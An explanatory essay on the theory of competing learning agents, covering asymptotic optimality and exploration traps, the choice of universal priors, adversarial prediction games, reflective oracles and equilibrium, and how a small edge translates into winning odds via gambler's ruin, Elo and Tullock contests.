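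At the start, the uncertain action is worth trying once because it has a 1/4 chance of yielding 1 immediately. A policy that tries it once has an expected score of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it on step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never yield 1 rises to 102/103. Another try would then have an expected score of at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe 0.5 forever and would not detect the change if the uncertain action started yielding 1 on step 1,000.

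Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), proved that weakly asymptotically optimal agents exist for some discount functions, including geometric ones, when environments are deterministic and computable. They also proved that no such agent is computable. Any agent that can be built is computable, so asymptotic optimality over all computable environments can't rank real competitors.

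Several idealised agents nevertheless have versions of the property. Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. It explores whenever the information it expects to gain is above a threshold that falls over time. Each burst lasts for an effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all the remaining discount weight. The total information to be gained is finite, so the bursts become rarer, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal as long as its effective horizon doesn't grow too fast.

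An agent using Thompson sampling explores by picking one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acting for an effective horizon as if it were the true one, and then picking again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps picking it from time to time and learns how much reward the best policy would bring. An environment that wrongly predicts higher reward loses probability when the agent tests it.

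Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it keeps making occasional tests that lower its reward. In their 2015 list of optimality criteria, Leike and Hutter marked strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof covers only deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent that explores at random with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discounting is geometric or similar.

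None of these results bounds how long an agent takes to start performing well. Leike and colleagues show why this matters with an example of 1,001 levers. The first pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the remaining 999 pay nothing. If γ is 0.99 and each of the other levers is equally likely to be the one that pays 1, the best Bayesian policy is to pull the first lever forever. This policy never finds the best lever, but it earns only 0.001 less per step than pulling that lever would.

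Thompson sampling tests about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one. Even at one step per lever, it would give up about 500 units of reward. After that, it earns 0.001 more per step than the Bayesian agent, so it needs about 500,000 steps to catch up. If the competition ends sooner, Thompson sampling loses despite its asymptotic guarantee.

An agent can also fail the strong test while losing very little reward. Leike and colleagues give the example of a policy that chooses between two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and picks the worse lever on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It loses only 20 units of reward in the first million steps. But its score falls short by at least 1 − γ every time it picks the worse lever, so the shortfall never converges to zero.

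### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, so it does not count what the agent has already lost. If a trading agent goes bankrupt and can never trade again, its score and the best achievable score are both 0, so it is now acting optimally. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, identifies asymptotic optimality as the only nontrivial objective criterion among those he examined, and warns about this problem with such traps.

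Cohen and colleagues found that the guarantee makes such traps hard to avoid. They first show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some action ten times, gets nothing good and gives up. Another computable environment is identical to the true one up to that point, but in it the eleventh try leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart without trying again. If it never does, it falls short forever in the second environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies to the twelfth try, and to long sequences of actions.

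Suppose one of these sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an agent that acts freely in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability to do anything else. They prove that every strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, and prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

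The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't let the agent stay close to the maximum reward forever. If it did, the agent could find that reward and stop exploring. According to the paper, even without this assumption, the result applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

Cohen and colleagues recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. A rival that never jumps has no guarantee of asymptotic optimality, but it will probably last longer. AIXI also lacks the guarantee because it gives up on exploration, which seemed reasonable to the researchers in light of their result.

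A weaker guarantee holds in environments that allow recovery from mistakes. Leike and colleagues show that if an agent can always regain most of the reward it lost through a bad start, and the discount function is well behaved, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling gives up goes to zero. The recovery assumption may suit an advertising system that chooses between two slogans, but it poorly fits a contest in which the first agent to make a serious mistake is eliminated.

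Cohen and colleagues propose another way around the problem. Their agent, Mentee, explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so less often as it learns. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, provided that Mentee doesn't keep planning further ahead. This theorem does compare two agents in every computable environment. But the comparison holds because Mentee learns from the mentor's choices, so it doesn't extend to a competitor that doesn't share its methods.

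### The search for a natural prior

Nobody would give an agent a dogmatic prior on purpose, so a defender of the original theorems could argue that agents should be ranked under a natural prior, one from a universal machine with no strange biases built in. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter still described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". If theorists could agree on one machine, they would at least all get the same ranking from the average score.

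Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. For example, the machine behind the indifference prior has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it must be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime changes. The difficulty is finding a rule that excludes such machines without choosing a favourite in advance.

One proposal requires short compilers in both directions between a candidate machine and some reference machine. A program that describes the dogmatic machine on the reference machine has to include a description of the policy π, so the rule would exclude a dogma that takes a million bits to state. It would be much less effective against a simple dogma such as "always do nothing". It also requires someone to choose the reference machine, which is the original problem again. According to Hibbard, Legg and Hutter suggested using the machine with the fewest states, but this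 too depends on a convention about how to build machines.

Markus Müller tried in 2010 to do without a reference machine. He considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, with shorter compilers making a move more likely. If the process settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's natural weight. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable pattern exists.

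*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests treating the choice of a universal machine as a choice of encoding, because all universal machines can simulate the same set of Turing machines and differ only in how they encode them. It may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. This makes the problem clearer but, according to the treatise, doesn't solve it.

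Legg and Joel Veness had to choose a reference machine when they turned Legg-Hutter intelligence into a test that a computer can run. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they say that no universal machine is canonical and that the choice matters for agents of limited ability. They expected AIXI to do well on any machine if it could first train on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's results show that it can do very badly without such training. Legg and Veness add that a complex reference machine should probably resemble the structure of the real world. That would make the ranking more useful for choosing an agent, but no longer neutral over all possible worlds.

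In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still cited the dogmatic prior as an example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour.

### Letting environments vote

Another approach is to drop the weights and consider only which agent does better in each environment. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters. Each one votes for the agent that collects more reward there, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 produces an equivalent environment, so the size of a lead has no fixed meaning.

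Voting and averaging can rank the same policies differently. In the example with two levers and three environments, always pulling left wins the vote because it does better in two of the environments, but the other policy has the higher average. Simple majority voting can also produce a cycle, which is a well-known flaw. If three agents finish in the order ABC in one environment, BCA in the second and CAB in the third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

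Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the difficulty is general. Suppose a rule always produces a consistent ranking of at least three options from the preferences of finitely many voters. Suppose it also meets two mild conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two. Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences decide the ranking.

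Alexander avoids this problem when there are infinitely many environments by using an ultrafilter, which specifies the sets of environments that count as winning. For every set, either it or its complement is winning, but not both. Adding environments to a winning set leaves it winning, and the overlap of two winning sets is also winning. If agent A beats B on a winning set and B beats C on another, A beats C at least on their overlap, so the ranking has no cycles.

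Choosing an ultrafilter raises the same problem as choosing a prior. Suppose one agent does better in every even-numbered environment and its rival does better in every odd-numbered one. Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments must form a winning set, and which one does depends on the ultrafilter. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters that avoid dictatorship exist, but they can't write one down explicitly. Alexander's comparison is therefore useful for proving theorems about rankings but can't rank two actual agents. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the comparison to prove theorems because the paper could not prove the corresponding results for Legg-Hutter intelligence.

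### A high average and a particular contest

Even a universally accepted prior would only settle which agent has the higher average performance across environments. A contest takes place in one environment, where a specialist may be much better. Hibbard gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a car controlled by AIXI, which starts without specific knowledge of roads, whereas Google's car came with maps and rules written by engineers. AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving, but that wouldn't help it compete for a contract to carry passengers.

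The right comparison for the contract is between the two agents' scores in that environment, which includes whatever the rival does. Even then, the agent with the higher score may not be the likely winner, because a score is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose one agent always earns 0.50, while the other has a 40% chance of earning 1.00 and a 60% chance of earning 0.30. The second agent has the higher score, 0.58 to 0.50, but it loses 60% of the time if the contract goes to whichever agent earns more on the day.

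## What changes when the environment contains a rival

Unlike a door or a lever, a rival can study how an agent behaves and change its own behaviour to exploit what it finds. The simplest game with such a rival has two players, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose a bit, 0 or 1, without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. A goalkeeper facing a penalty is in roughly the predictor's position, because he wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses.

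Either player can win half the rounds on average by flipping a coin. To win more, a player needs an advantage over its rival, and the theory of this game specifies fairly precisely what kind and how large.

### Every predictor loses to some evader

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers computer programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next one. An evader with a copy of such a program can run it to see its guess, then choose the other bit. The evader can do this in every round, so the predictor never guesses correctly.

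Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the evader plays 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the evader plays 0. The bits are now tied, so the predictor guesses 0 again and the evader plays 1. The resulting sequence, 101010 and so on, is easy to predict, but this predictor gets every bit wrong.

Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. It works against any computable predictor, so no computable predictor beats every computable evader. A predictor that sometimes guesses at random still wins at most about half the rounds, because the evader can estimate the probability of each guess and play the less likely bit. A predictor can also beat an evader if it has a copy of the evader's program, because it can run the program and output the same bit.

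Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. He proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits. If a 1,000-bit predictor could learn every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits, it could learn the sequence generated by a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess, because that program is only slightly longer than 1,000 bits. But the predictor gets every term of that sequence wrong, which is a contradiction. Powerful predictors therefore have to be complex, however much time and data they have. Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity.

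A longer program isn't always better, though. A program that outputs a million arbitrary bits and then 0s forever is very long, but after those million bits it loses every round to a predictor that always guesses 0. The evader that wins every round against a particular predictor does so because it contains a copy of that predictor, and it may be only a few instructions longer.

### A race for computing power

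If each round has a deadline and the predictor uses all the available time, an evader with a copy of the predictor's code can finish running it before the deadline only if the evader has faster hardware. A slight lead in speed is enough for the evader to win every round.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) works out how much computing a player needs without that copy. It builds on a lemma of Legg's that for any computable time limit, such as 2ⁿ steps for the n-th bit, some predictor learns to predict every sequence that a program can produce within the limit. Those sequences don't react to the predictor, and Hibbard extended the result to evaders that do. Since the game is symmetric, some evader also learns to evade every predictor that runs within the limit.

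After n rounds, Hibbard's predictor chooses its next guess as follows:

1. List every program of up to n bits.
2. Run each one as an evader against the guesses made so far, for as many steps as the time limit allows.
3. Discard any program that doesn't reproduce the bits the rival has played.
4. Guess the next bit of the first program left on the list.

Once n is large enough, the list includes the rival's program. Programs earlier on the list can still cause wrong guesses, but each wrong guess rules out the program that caused it. There are finitely many such programs, so the errors eventually stop and the predictor wins every round from then on.

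Hibbard's summary is that agents with greater computational resources will win, but the proof requires a very large advantage. By round 100 there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs on the list, and the predictor gives each of them as much time as the rival may use. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) reduces the computation by considering only the first n programs on a fixed list at round n. The predictor then has to wait until it reaches its rival. A 100-bit rival could be around number 10³⁰ on the list, and the proof guarantees nothing before that round. Neither version guarantees a win to a player with 1% more computing power than its rival, or even 1,000 times more.

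Information about the rival can greatly reduce the computing power the predictor needs. If the evader is one of 1,000 known programs, the predictor can run all the remaining candidates each round and guess the move most of them would make. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of them, so the predictor makes at most nine errors. It needs about 1,000 times the rival's computing power instead of 10³⁰ times.

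Computation also has physical limits. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. A time limit of 2ⁿ steps exceeds that number for every n above 400. A predictor built for this time limit could learn any sequence that anything in the universe could have generated, but running it would take more operations than the universe can have performed.

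A player can also stop the race by choosing truly at random, because it then wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, however powerful. Hibbard points out that an opponent with enough computing power can defeat pseudo-random choices, which a program calculates from a starting number called a seed. This may again take a great deal of computing power. Searching all 128-bit seeds means checking about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, which would take roughly 10 trillion years at a billion billion per second.

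### Experiments with lookup tables

Hibbard tested whether the race also occurs between players with modest resources by writing a predictor and an evader that learn from lookup tables. The tables store earlier stretches of play, so a larger table lets a player recognise longer patterns. By default, both players start with tables of the same size. The winner of each round gets a larger table and the loser gets a smaller one. The program also inserts occasional random choices so that it doesn't play the same game every time.

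Over a broad range of settings in Hibbard's game, one player eventually took all the table space and kept it. When he made the random choices more frequent, the game became stable and neither player could hold on to everything. He also included a setting that makes the total table space grow, to represent games in which both sides can gain. He doesn't report how that setting affected the loser's chances, so the evidence that a loser can recover comes only from increasing the randomness.

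The size of a predictor's table can sharply affect how well it does against an evader. Suppose an evader repeats the bits 0000100110101111 forever. Every run of three bits in this cycle occurs twice, once followed by a 0 and once by a 1, so a predictor with one fixed guess for each three-bit run has 8 table entries and gets exactly half the bits right. Every run of four bits occurs only once, so a table with 16 entries can get every bit right. Adding entries may not help at all until the table reaches 16.

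Randomness might help the loser because it disrupts long patterns more than short ones, and only the larger table can store the long ones. If each bit has a 10% chance of being random, a run of four bits contains no random ones about 66% of the time, while a run of ten contains none only 35% of the time.

Such small programs can show that a feedback loop is enough for one player to take everything, but not how common such loops are, because Hibbard built this one into the rules by giving the winner more table space. Winning a chess game, for example, doesn't give a player more mental capacity for the next one. The experiments also don't measure the value of a small head start. Since the players normally began with equal tables, the eventual winner may have won because of a better-suited algorithm or a few lucky rounds.

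Hibbard sees versions of the game in financial markets, warfare and politics, and suggests that the race for computing power may reasonably explain growing income inequality in the information economy. He expects AI to give control to a small group of humans rather than take it from humans. A trading firm can spend its profits on faster computers, so the feedback loop is plausible there. But the experiments contain no workers, taxes or new firms, and can't show whether this explanation of inequality is better than any other.

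In his later book, Hibbard treats the same two concerns as design problems. He proposes agents that model themselves, partly so they can judge how valuable more computing resources would be to them and avoid being predictable to other agents.

### Ranking agents by the rivals they beat

If predictors differ in which evaders they can beat, those evaders could be used to measure intelligence. Hibbard proposed a scale of this kind in 2011, and Alexander and Hibbard restate it with a small error corrected. The scale uses a list of functions g₁, g₂, g₃, …, each of which sets how much time an evader may take as the game gets longer. The limit for level m is the largest value that any of the first m functions has reached so far. A predictor's intelligence is the highest m for which it learns to predict every evader that eventually stays within that limit.

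The corrected definition measures an evader's running time by its slowest response to any possible history of a given length. For example, there are four possible histories of guesses after two rounds, so the evader's running time is the time it takes to give the slowest of its four responses.

Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can calculate this measure, or even decide in general which of two predictors has the higher level. Their proof relies on the fact that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish. They take a strong predictor and a weak one that always guesses 1. For any program M, they define a third predictor that guesses 1 until M finishes and copies the strong predictor afterwards. The third predictor ranks above the weak one if and only if M finishes. A program that could compare any two predictors would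 therefore solve the halting problem.

They also separate the general idea, ranking predictors by how fast the running times of the rivals they defeat grow, from the particular list of functions that Hibbard used. Other ways of comparing growth rates give other rankings, and some sort predictors into categories without assigning numbers. Because someone has to choose the list, Hibbard's scale has a weaker version of the problem with universal priors.

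A high level on this scale may be of little use in an actual contest. A predictor can have a very high level even if it loses a billion rounds to each new evader before it stops making errors. Another predictor that wins 999 of every 1,000 rounds forever has a level of 0 if one first-level evader keeps causing occasional errors. In a contest of a million rounds, the second predictor would win far more rounds.

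Researchers who build intelligence tests face a related difficulty when they include other agents. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes an earlier test without other agents, in which humans scored about as well as fairly simple algorithms, possibly because the test hardly measured social intelligence. But if opponents are added, the test's difficulty depends on how intelligent they are, and intelligence is what the test was supposed to measure.

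One proposed solution to this circularity is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which builds a population of opponents over generations. The first generation consists mostly of very simple agents. They interact in a randomly chosen environment, and each agent's rewards determine how likely it is to be replaced by another. Each later generation should contain more capable agents and therefore provide a harder test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say the full process appears intractable, so a practical test would have to approximate it.

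In one existing test, agents move between nine cells and collect rewards. In a competitive version of this test, agents that land on the same cell divide its reward equally. An agent that takes a reward of 1 when it is alone gets 0.5 if a rival makes the same move, although its own behaviour hasn't changed. Adding a third agent could change the scores of the first two again, and by different amounts, so a small lead in one population may disappear in another.

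### Randomness and equilibrium

Averages over environments also don't capture the value of being unpredictable. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Quarel and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that picks one of several policies at random before it starts. Its expected reward in any environment is the weighted average of the policies' expected rewards. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so true randomness gives no advantage on measures such as Legg-Hutter intelligence.

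The argument depends on the environment staying the same while the agent changes its policy. A rival that learns which policy the agent uses can change its own in response. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In the prediction game, which they call matching pennies, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neither can then expect to win more than half the time.

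Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, studied a version in which the players are programs and the game goes on forever. Each player commits to a program at the start, possibly chosen at random, and after that the program's bits depend only on the record of who won each round. If the players could flip a new coin every round, both would still win half the time. Without those flips, the game has no equilibrium if the players can use any program that always produces an answer.

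This is because one random choice at the start adds only a limited amount of unpredictability. Whatever probabilities the evader uses to pick its program, some finite list of programs covers at least 99% of the total probability. A predictor that knows the list can imitate the first program and move to the next after each error. If the evader picked the 500th program, the predictor stops losing after fewer than 500 errors. On average, it wins at least 99% of rounds in the long run.

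The evader could use the same method against the predictor and do the opposite of what each listed program would do. Either player can therefore win almost everything if it knows the other's probabilities, so whatever strategies the two choose, at least one could do better by switching. A general-purpose learner with an elaborate program can still lose this way to a program that is no better in general but includes the right list.

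Brand and Dowe also study a version in which programs may run forever and failing to answer counts as playing 0. The predictor then has a strategy that loses only finitely many rounds to any evader. It can copy a program that never finishes by running it, since its own failure to answer also counts as 0. The evader would need to answer 1, but no general method can tell it that the program will never finish. The predictor's advantage disappears when each round has a deadline, because both players can then see whether a program finished in time, so the result does not show that imitators generally beat innovators.

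### Learning about a rival that is also learning

In most real contests, neither player has a list of the other's possible programs. A natural approach is to assign a probability to each policy the rival might have and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. This requires the rival's actual policy to have a positive probability at the start. Suppose the predictor believes that the evader will either always play 0 or always play 1, and the evader plays 0 and then 1. Both hypotheses now have a probability of zero, so the predictor can no longer use Bayes' rule to learn from the evader's moves.

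The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called the required positive probability a "grain of truth" in 1993. They proved that if all the players in an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth and act optimally given their beliefs, they eventually reach an ε-Nash equilibrium for any positive ε, however small. In this approximate Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy.

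The grain of truth is hard to obtain when the rival is also a Bayesian learner. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where it does hold, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also one of them, so each player's actual policy is among those the other considers. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever after some finite time.

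The example no longer works if the players add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, to their list of policies. A player that suspects its rival of using tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after both have defected, because its rival would then do the same. No policy on the enlarged list does that. The best response is therefore outside the list, and each player assigns zero probability to the policy the other actually uses.

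AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale, because its mixture leaves out any environment that contains a second AIXI. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the things it models. Two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. Several impossibility results since 1997 show that a set of policies with certain combinations of desirable properties can't contain a grain of truth.

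### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a program, an input and a number p, and answers whether the program would output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

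The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would output 0 and the answer would be wrong. If it always said no, the program would output 1 and the answer would again be wrong. So the oracle says yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random. This program is much like the evader in Legg's diagonal argument, but here the only consistent result is the coin flip of the equilibrium.

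An agent can use the oracle to predict a rival by asking whether the probability of the rival's next action is above p, and trying different values of p until it has narrowed that probability down. The rival can do the same to the agent. Leike and colleagues show that the set of policies computable with a reflective oracle contains every computable policy and also the best responses to the relevant beliefs about the set. Every player's policy can therefore have a positive probability in the beliefs of all the others.

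No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one by repeatedly revising its answers, which converge to the correct ones. Such an oracle is called "limit-computable". The program's output doesn't show how close the current answer is to the correct one, so an agent that has to act by a deadline can't know whether that answer is accurate.

A Bayesian agent may explore too little when the game itself is unknown, even if its prior contains a grain of truth, so Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. They prove that if all agents use it in an unknown computable environment, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above zero.

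*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which the players know the game and repeat it forever. It shares two of the 2016 paper's three authors and states that the earlier paper did not fully and correctly formulate or prove a solution to that case. The new proof shows that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in this case. Players can randomise in that equilibrium, as in matching pennies, although Bayes' rule does not require them to.

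Both results rely on all the players using the same oracle. When several sets of mutual expectations are consistent, the oracle selects one, and every player's predictions agree with it. Agents built separately by two companies would not share an oracle unless the companies arranged one.

Meulemans and colleagues observe that an agent's rivals form beliefs about the agent, so it has to treat itself as part of the world to predict them accurately. Their embedded Bayesian agents therefore predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, and remain uncertain about both until they learn more. According to the paper, idealised agents of this kind can reach consistent predictions of one another and "infinite-order theory of mind", in which each agent takes into account what the other expects, what the other expects it to expect, and so on without end.

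### What equilibrium means for a slightly better agent

None of these theorems implies that a slightly better agent wins. The convergence theorems don't include a measure of ability, so they can't represent one player being 1% better than another. All players have access to the same oracle and differ in their beliefs, rewards and positions in the game. The theorems describe what play converges to given unlimited time, and one player may go bankrupt long before it converges.

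Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't determine who gets what. Suppose two agents can each bid for one of two contracts, one worth $10 million and the other $1 million. If they bid for the same contract, neither gets anything. In one equilibrium the first agent gets the large contract and the second gets the small one, and in another it is the other way round. Once either outcome is established, the agent with the small contract can't gain by changing its bid, even if it is slightly better at carrying out contracts. Early luck or initial expectations could have decided which agent got the $10 million.

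When two players are directly opposed, equilibrium play can limit an advantage much more tightly. Suppose a penalty taker always scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If the goalkeeper dives the right way, he saves every shot to the left and 96% of shots to the right. If the kicker always shot to the right, the goalkeeper would always dive there, and the kicker would score only 4% of his penalties. In equilibrium, he shoots to the right 51% of the time and scores 51% of his penalties, one percentage point more than he would without his advantage on that side.

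A better player can win more than the equilibrium amount if its rival plays badly. A predictor that notices an evader playing 1 in 60% of rounds can win 60% of them by always guessing 1. But this makes the predictor easy to predict, and an evader that notices can switch to 0 and win every round. A stronger player can safely exploit a mistake only until its rival reacts, so the speed of learning may matter more than a small difference in skill.

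Weak opponents also affect the standings in a tournament. A player that flips coins against 100 opponents can expect to win half its rounds, even against programs it could easily have predicted. A player that wins 60% of its rounds against ten weak opponents and half against the other ninety averages 51%. It finishes ahead of the coin flipper, although it has no advantage when the two play each other.

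The equilibrium limits a player's expected result in one round, but not how the winner can use what it wins. If every win gave the winner a larger table, as in Hibbard's experiments, a player with a 51% chance of winning the first round could have a better chance in the second.

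## From a small edge to the odds of winning

An agent with a 51% chance of winning a game loses almost half the time. Its chance of winning a contest of many games can be much higher, depending on how the rules combine the games. Suppose two agents play a fixed number of independent games and whoever wins more games wins the contest. The better agent wins the contest about 58% of the time if they play 101 games, 74% if they play 1,001 and 98% if they play 10,001.

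More games help the better agent because skill adds up faster than luck. After n games, an agent that wins 51% of the time can expect to have won 0.01n more than half of them, while chance typically moves the total up or down by about 0.5√n. These figures are 1 and 5 after 100 games, so luck dominates, but they are 100 and 50 after 10,000 games. Halving the edge quadruples the number of games needed for the same odds. An agent that wins 50.1% of its games needs about a million of them to have a 98% chance of finishing ahead.

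Real contests often violate the assumption that games are independent. In *CodeClash* (2025), language models submit programs that compete over several rounds. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament, and the last decisive round breaks ties. A round's score can depend on earlier rounds. If winning one round makes winning the next more likely, early luck averages out more slowly. In the extreme case, where the first winner also wins every later round, a model with a 51% chance of winning the first round has a 51% chance of winning the tournament, however many rounds follow.

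### Playing until one side is broke

Some contests continue until one side has nothing left. Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. Suppose each agent starts with n units and they bet one unit on every game. Let h(k) be the better agent's chance of ending up with everything when it holds k units. It wins the next game with probability 0.51, so

h(k) = 0.51 h(k + 1) + 0.49 h(k − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra unit raises the agent's chance by 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, times as much as the previous unit did. Adding up the increases gives, for equal starting stakes,

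chance of taking everything = 1 / (1 + (0.49/0.51)ⁿ)

With stakes of 10 units, the side with the edge has about a 60% chance of winning, and the contest lasts about 99 games on average. With stakes of 100 units, its chance rises to about 98%, and the average length to about 4,820 games.

The better agent's odds of winning therefore depend heavily on the size of the bets. If both agents start with $100, the better one ends up with all the money 51% of the time with $100 bets, 60% with $10 bets and 98% with $1 bets. The weaker agent has a better chance with a few large bets, because they leave more to luck.

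A rival that starts with more units can also cancel the edge. If the better agent starts with 10 units and its rival with 17, each is equally likely to win. Against a rival with 90 units, the better agent ends up with everything only 34% of the time, though that is still much better than the 10% it could expect in a fair game.

### Ratings and extra effort

Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. For a lead of d points, the chance is

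1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point Elo lead gives an agent about a 51.4% chance of winning one game, and a 51% chance corresponds to a lead of about 7 points. Elo ratings summarise past results, so they don't measure how much an agent would gain by spending more on the contest.

Economists often model that with the Tullock contest function, named after Gordon Tullock. If two agents put in efforts x and y, such as money or computing power, the first wins with probability

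xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r sets how strongly the result depends on effort. At r = 0 the contest is a coin flip. The table shows how a 1% lead in effort affects the odds of winning at higher exponents.

| r | Chance of winning with 1% more effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% |
| 10 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

In the limit, the agent that puts in more effort always wins, however small its lead. In an auction that goes to the highest bidder, for example, a bid of $1,000,001 always beats a bid of $1,000,000.

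The two formulas agree if an agent's Elo lead is 400 × r × log₁₀(x/y), so measurements of how ratings rise with effort can provide an estimate of r. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves a result that corresponds to r = 1. Suppose one agent makes n independent attempts at a problem, its rival makes m attempts of the same average quality and spread, and the best single attempt wins. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins with probability n/(n + m). An agent that makes 101 attempts against its rival's 100 wins 50.25% of the time.

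In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found a similar result in Hex, where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Over the range where more computing power helped, a tenfold increase in training raised an agent's rating by about 500 Elo points, which corresponds to an r of 1.25. An agent with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the time. By the same curve, an agent with 1% more would win about 50.3% of games. Extra computing power would give no advantage once both agents play perfectly.

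*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, two other board games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such curves are power laws in playing strength, which is the form the Tullock function uses.

The exponent r can change as effort increases. Liu, Mang and colleagues ran four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. Some agents initially gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, which means r was above 1. At the largest budgets, with all the problems pooled, every agent gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so r was below 1.

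How an agent uses its tokens can matter far more than having slightly more of them. On a packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three separate sessions earned a rating 264 Elo points higher than using them all in one long session. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the split approach an 82% chance of winning.

### When the better agent depends on the opponent

Elo gives every agent one number, which assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The game Colonel Blotto shows how this can fail. In one version, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Consider three plans:

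- Even: 11 trips to eight of the states and 12 to the other.
- Five-state: 20 trips to each of the first five states and none to the others.
- Spoiler: 96 trips to the first state, none to the next four and one to each of the last four.

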